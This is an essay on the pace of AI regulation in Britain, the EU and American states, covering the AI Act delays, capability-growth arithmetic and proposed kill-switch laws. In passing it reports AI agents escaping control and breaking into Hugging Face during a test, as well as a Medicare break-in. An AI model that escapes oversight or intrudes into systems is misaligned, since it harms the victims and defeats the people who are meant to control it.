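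The bill hadn't become law by the end of November, but it could still give Britain enforceable powers over some frontier developers long before a dedicated AI bill would. Because the bill is about the cyber security of essential services, those powers can help with an escaped agent that attacks a power company but are unlikely to cover a model that gives advice on biological weapons. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, notes that businesses would report near misses only voluntarily. IT Pro reported that Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned, before the amendment appeared, that even compulsory reports might come only from the "victims" (the operators of essential services) and not from AI developers.

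### The EU's two tracks

In Europe, the delay came after the law was passed, in setting standards and hiring staff. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates risky uses of AI separately from powerful models. A "high-risk" use is one that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is advanced enough to do serious harm across the EU.

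| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Its purpose | Its capabilities, which the Act presumes are high enough if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Who has duties | Makers and users of the system | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, provide human oversight | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
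| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Original dates | August 2026 for listed uses, August 2027 for products | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Dates after the Omnibus | December 2027 and August 2028 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

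The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. It can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why one track slipped

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires a hiring system to be suitably accurate, for example, but without standards its maker may not know how to measure accuracy or what evidence a regulator will accept. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work this out, while a small one may have to guess. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

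The second track needed less preparation. Experts appointed by the Commission wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, without waiting for formal European standards. Only a few companies build models with systemic risk, and a single office supervises them, whereas the high-risk rules apply to many thousands of organisations in 27 countries.

Civil-rights groups, including the European Digital Rights network, opposed the delay. In response to the argument about standards, critics say that the duties are in the statute itself and that standards only make it easier to show compliance. Companies that prepared on time have also lost money compared with those that waited. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start therefore lets more systems escape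 the rules, some for years.

The official reason is stronger for some duties than for others. It would be hard to certify a medical device without an agreed test. But an employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that AI helps to assess them, and a benefits office can consider in advance which claimants its software might harm. Legislators could have postponed only the more technical duties.

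The delay shifted the balance toward catastrophic risks, although nobody announced a change in priorities. Many of the postponed duties address discrimination and wrong automated decisions, while the powers that took effect on schedule concern frontier models. People still have some protection from discrimination and data protection laws, and from the Act's bans on a few practices, which have applied since 2025.

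The Omnibus also brought forward protection against one present harm by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect. A narrow ban needs much less technical preparation than a system for checking every hiring tool, so protections against present harms aren't always the ones delayed.

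In Britain, delay shifted the balance towards present harms instead. Ministers prioritised specific laws on problems such as children's safety online, while the programme no longer included the bill on frontier developers. Britain therefore relies more on AISI's budget and on voluntary access to protect against catastrophic risk than the 2024 promise implied.

### How far AI can advance during a delay

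One way to judge a delay is by how much AI capabilities grow during it. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of *t* months. For the 16-month delay to the EU's rules on listed high-risk uses, this factor depends heavily on *d*.

| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Growth in 16 months |
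|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks | 4 times |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | About 5 times |
| 5 months | Slightly slower than AISI's estimate for cyber tasks in February 2026 | About 9 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic's estimate of June 2026 | 16 times |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | About 44 times |

The METR figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and Anthropic's from *When AI builds itself* (2026). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's two estimates and adds that the strongest models since February have improved even faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also gives a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which uses tasks that models complete 80% of the time. These organisations use different tasks and periods,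 so the table shows a range of estimates rather than a steady acceleration. METR has corrected some of its recent results downward since January.

The same arithmetic makes Britain's longer delay look worse. In the 28 months from July 2024 to November 2026, task length would have grown 16-fold if it doubled every seven months and 128-fold if it doubled every four. Officials who prepared a bill in 2024 for models that could work alone for a few minutes would have had to reconsider it for agents that could work for many hours.

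Task length doesn't measure risk, however. A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because the danger also depends on who can use it, what they want, how reliably it follows instructions and how good society's defences are. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless where one mistake ruins a plan. Governments should also look at the harm AI has actually caused. According to Lynch and Corbett, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of that increase might have come from investigators getting better at recognising AI.

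The comparison is least useful for the EU's postponed duties, because a biased hiring tool can do great harm even if it can't work alone for a minute. If AI screens 500,000 job applications a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it will wrongly reject 80,000 in 16 months, even if the software doesn't improve at all. For present harms, the damage from a delay depends mostly on how many people the systems affect and how badly, whereas for frontier risk it depends more on what new abilities appear before the rules take effect.

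### The danger of writing the wrong rule

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the opposite danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, so they may regulate the wrong thing. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is so slow and expensive that governments may lose control over it. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

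British and American politicians have used the first half of the dilemma to argue for patience. Michelle Donelan, technology secretary in Britain's previous government, told MPs that she wanted to understand the risks "before we lurch to legislate", according to UK Parliament. In December 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House task force on AI, called it "foolish to assume we know enough about AI to pass one big bill", Claims Journal (2024) reported. He favoured a series of smaller laws focused on harmful outcomes. This seems sensible, but it works only if the smaller laws pass, and the 11 bills waiting for a vote in 2026 show that a gradual approach can easily stall at the start.

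The EU's experience supports part of their argument. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI and included no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added the second track. If they had passed the first draft quickly, Europe might have had protections against biased hiring sooner but no rules for frontier developers. The longer negotiation produced a broader law, but it also contributed to a wait of more than six and a half years between the proposal and the date the duties on hiring tools are due to apply.

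A proposed American law shows how an incident can lead to a poorly targeted rule. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

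Its thresholds could also become outdated. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers the system to others, that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If training methods become cheaper, a developer could produce an equally dangerous model with less than $100 million of computing. A new model might be dangerous long before it had earned $500 million. Congress could correct these problems in committee, which is an argument for letting a bill go through ordinary scrutiny even after an alarming incident.

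Companies may also respond to rules by delaying or withholding products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused the delays there, although data protection or online safety rules may have contributed. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better indication of the AI Act's effect, but companies might have had other reasons to treat the two markets differently.

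### California, New York and Illinois

American states have turned bills into binding rules for frontier AI faster than either Britain or Congress. According to Tam's *United States*, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028.

California's bill was introduced in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it that September. It took effect about 12 months after its introduction and only three months after he signed it. New York's bill was introduced in March 2025, and the governor signed it in December. It will take effect about 22 months after its introduction and roughly a year after the signing, and the state used part of that year to amend the law. Illinois has chosen the longest wait for its most demanding requirement, audits. At the end of November 2026, the first audits were still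 at least 13 months away.

California's speed looks less exceptional if the count starts with its first attempt. In February 2024, almost 23 months before the later law took effect, legislators introduced the broader bill that Newsom vetoed. After the veto, a panel of experts studied the subject, and in March 2025 the new bill's sponsor was considering which of the panel's draft recommendations to include, according to CalMatters (2025). The second bill could move quickly because much of the argument had already taken place.

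The duties also differ in how much preparation they need. Developers can meet California's publishing and reporting duties mostly with their own staff. An independent audit needs auditors who understand frontier models, a method for checking compliance, and rules against conflicts of interest. If Illinois had demanded audits within three months, developers might have bought superficial ones. California would rank first on speed alone, but Illinois may eventually have stronger evidence about whether companies follow their own rules.

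A voluntary scheme may produce some audits sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline falls only three months after companies signed the White House accord, and at least a year before audits begin in Illinois. But a company that hires an auditor to please the president could dismiss the auditor if the president loses interest or leaves office.

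Congress may eventually replace this mixture with a national standard. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the bills' timing is uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House. Until a federal law passes, protection from frontier risks will depend partly on the timetables of a few states.

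### Faster laws that governments can correct

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly wants British regulation to become more flexible so that it can keep pace with the technology. Legislators can do this in several ways, but each moves some of the delay or risk elsewhere.

*Delegated powers* let a parliament set the main duties in a statute and leave ministers or regulators to write the details. The EU has done this with its threshold for systemic risk, which the Commission can change without a new act. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules. Even with a short deadline, delegation doesn't remove the later stages. Under Britain's cyber amendment, ministers would still have to consult industry and write secondary legislation. Ministers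 may also decide not to use a power they have. A deadline for the first rules would help, provided the regulator already had people who could write them.

Delegation also reduces scrutiny. Smith complains that the British amendment arrived at the last substantive stage for making changes and left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. Her objection is reasonable even if ministers need the powers, because legislators had little time to spot a badly drawn definition. Parliament could limit the danger by stating in the act which harms justify an order, giving companies a right of appeal, and requiring a vote soon after ministers use an emergency power.

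Review dates make it easier to correct a law passed on weak evidence. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether its list of high-risk uses needs changing. A sunset clause is stricter because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. This suits an unusual emergency power, such as an order to shut down a data centre, because ministers would have to justify keeping it. Sunset clauses are more dangerous for ordinary protections. If a duty to explain automated decisions expired during an election or a budget dispute, people would lose that protection even though nobody had voted to remove it.

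*Capability triggers* shorten the lag only if the regulator has its laboratory, staff and legal access in place before a model reaches the specified ability. If it starts hiring only once the trigger is met, the same delay begins later. Triggers also do little about discrimination or fraud, where the harmful ability has existed for years and enforcement is usually what is missing.

Drafting before a crisis may be the easiest remedy. Officials can publish a draft bill, consult on definitions and test it against past incidents before ministers are ready to introduce it. The British government could have done this at any time after July 2024, and Parliament would then have had an official text to debate when the agents escaped in 2026. Instead, MPs received ControlAI's superintelligence bill that September (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). An outside group can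 draft competent legislation, but it chooses which danger to address, and officials haven't had to work out how they would enforce it.

A draft prepared in advance can become outdated too, so officials would need to revisit it regularly. They could test it against each new incident, checking who would have had to report it, who could have stopped it and whether the penalty would have applied. They could use the Medicare break-in to check whether the draft covered internal research models, and a case of biased hiring to check whether a rejected applicant could find out that AI was involved. Testing the draft against both kinds of case would also make it less likely that the most recent incident determines which people the law protects first.
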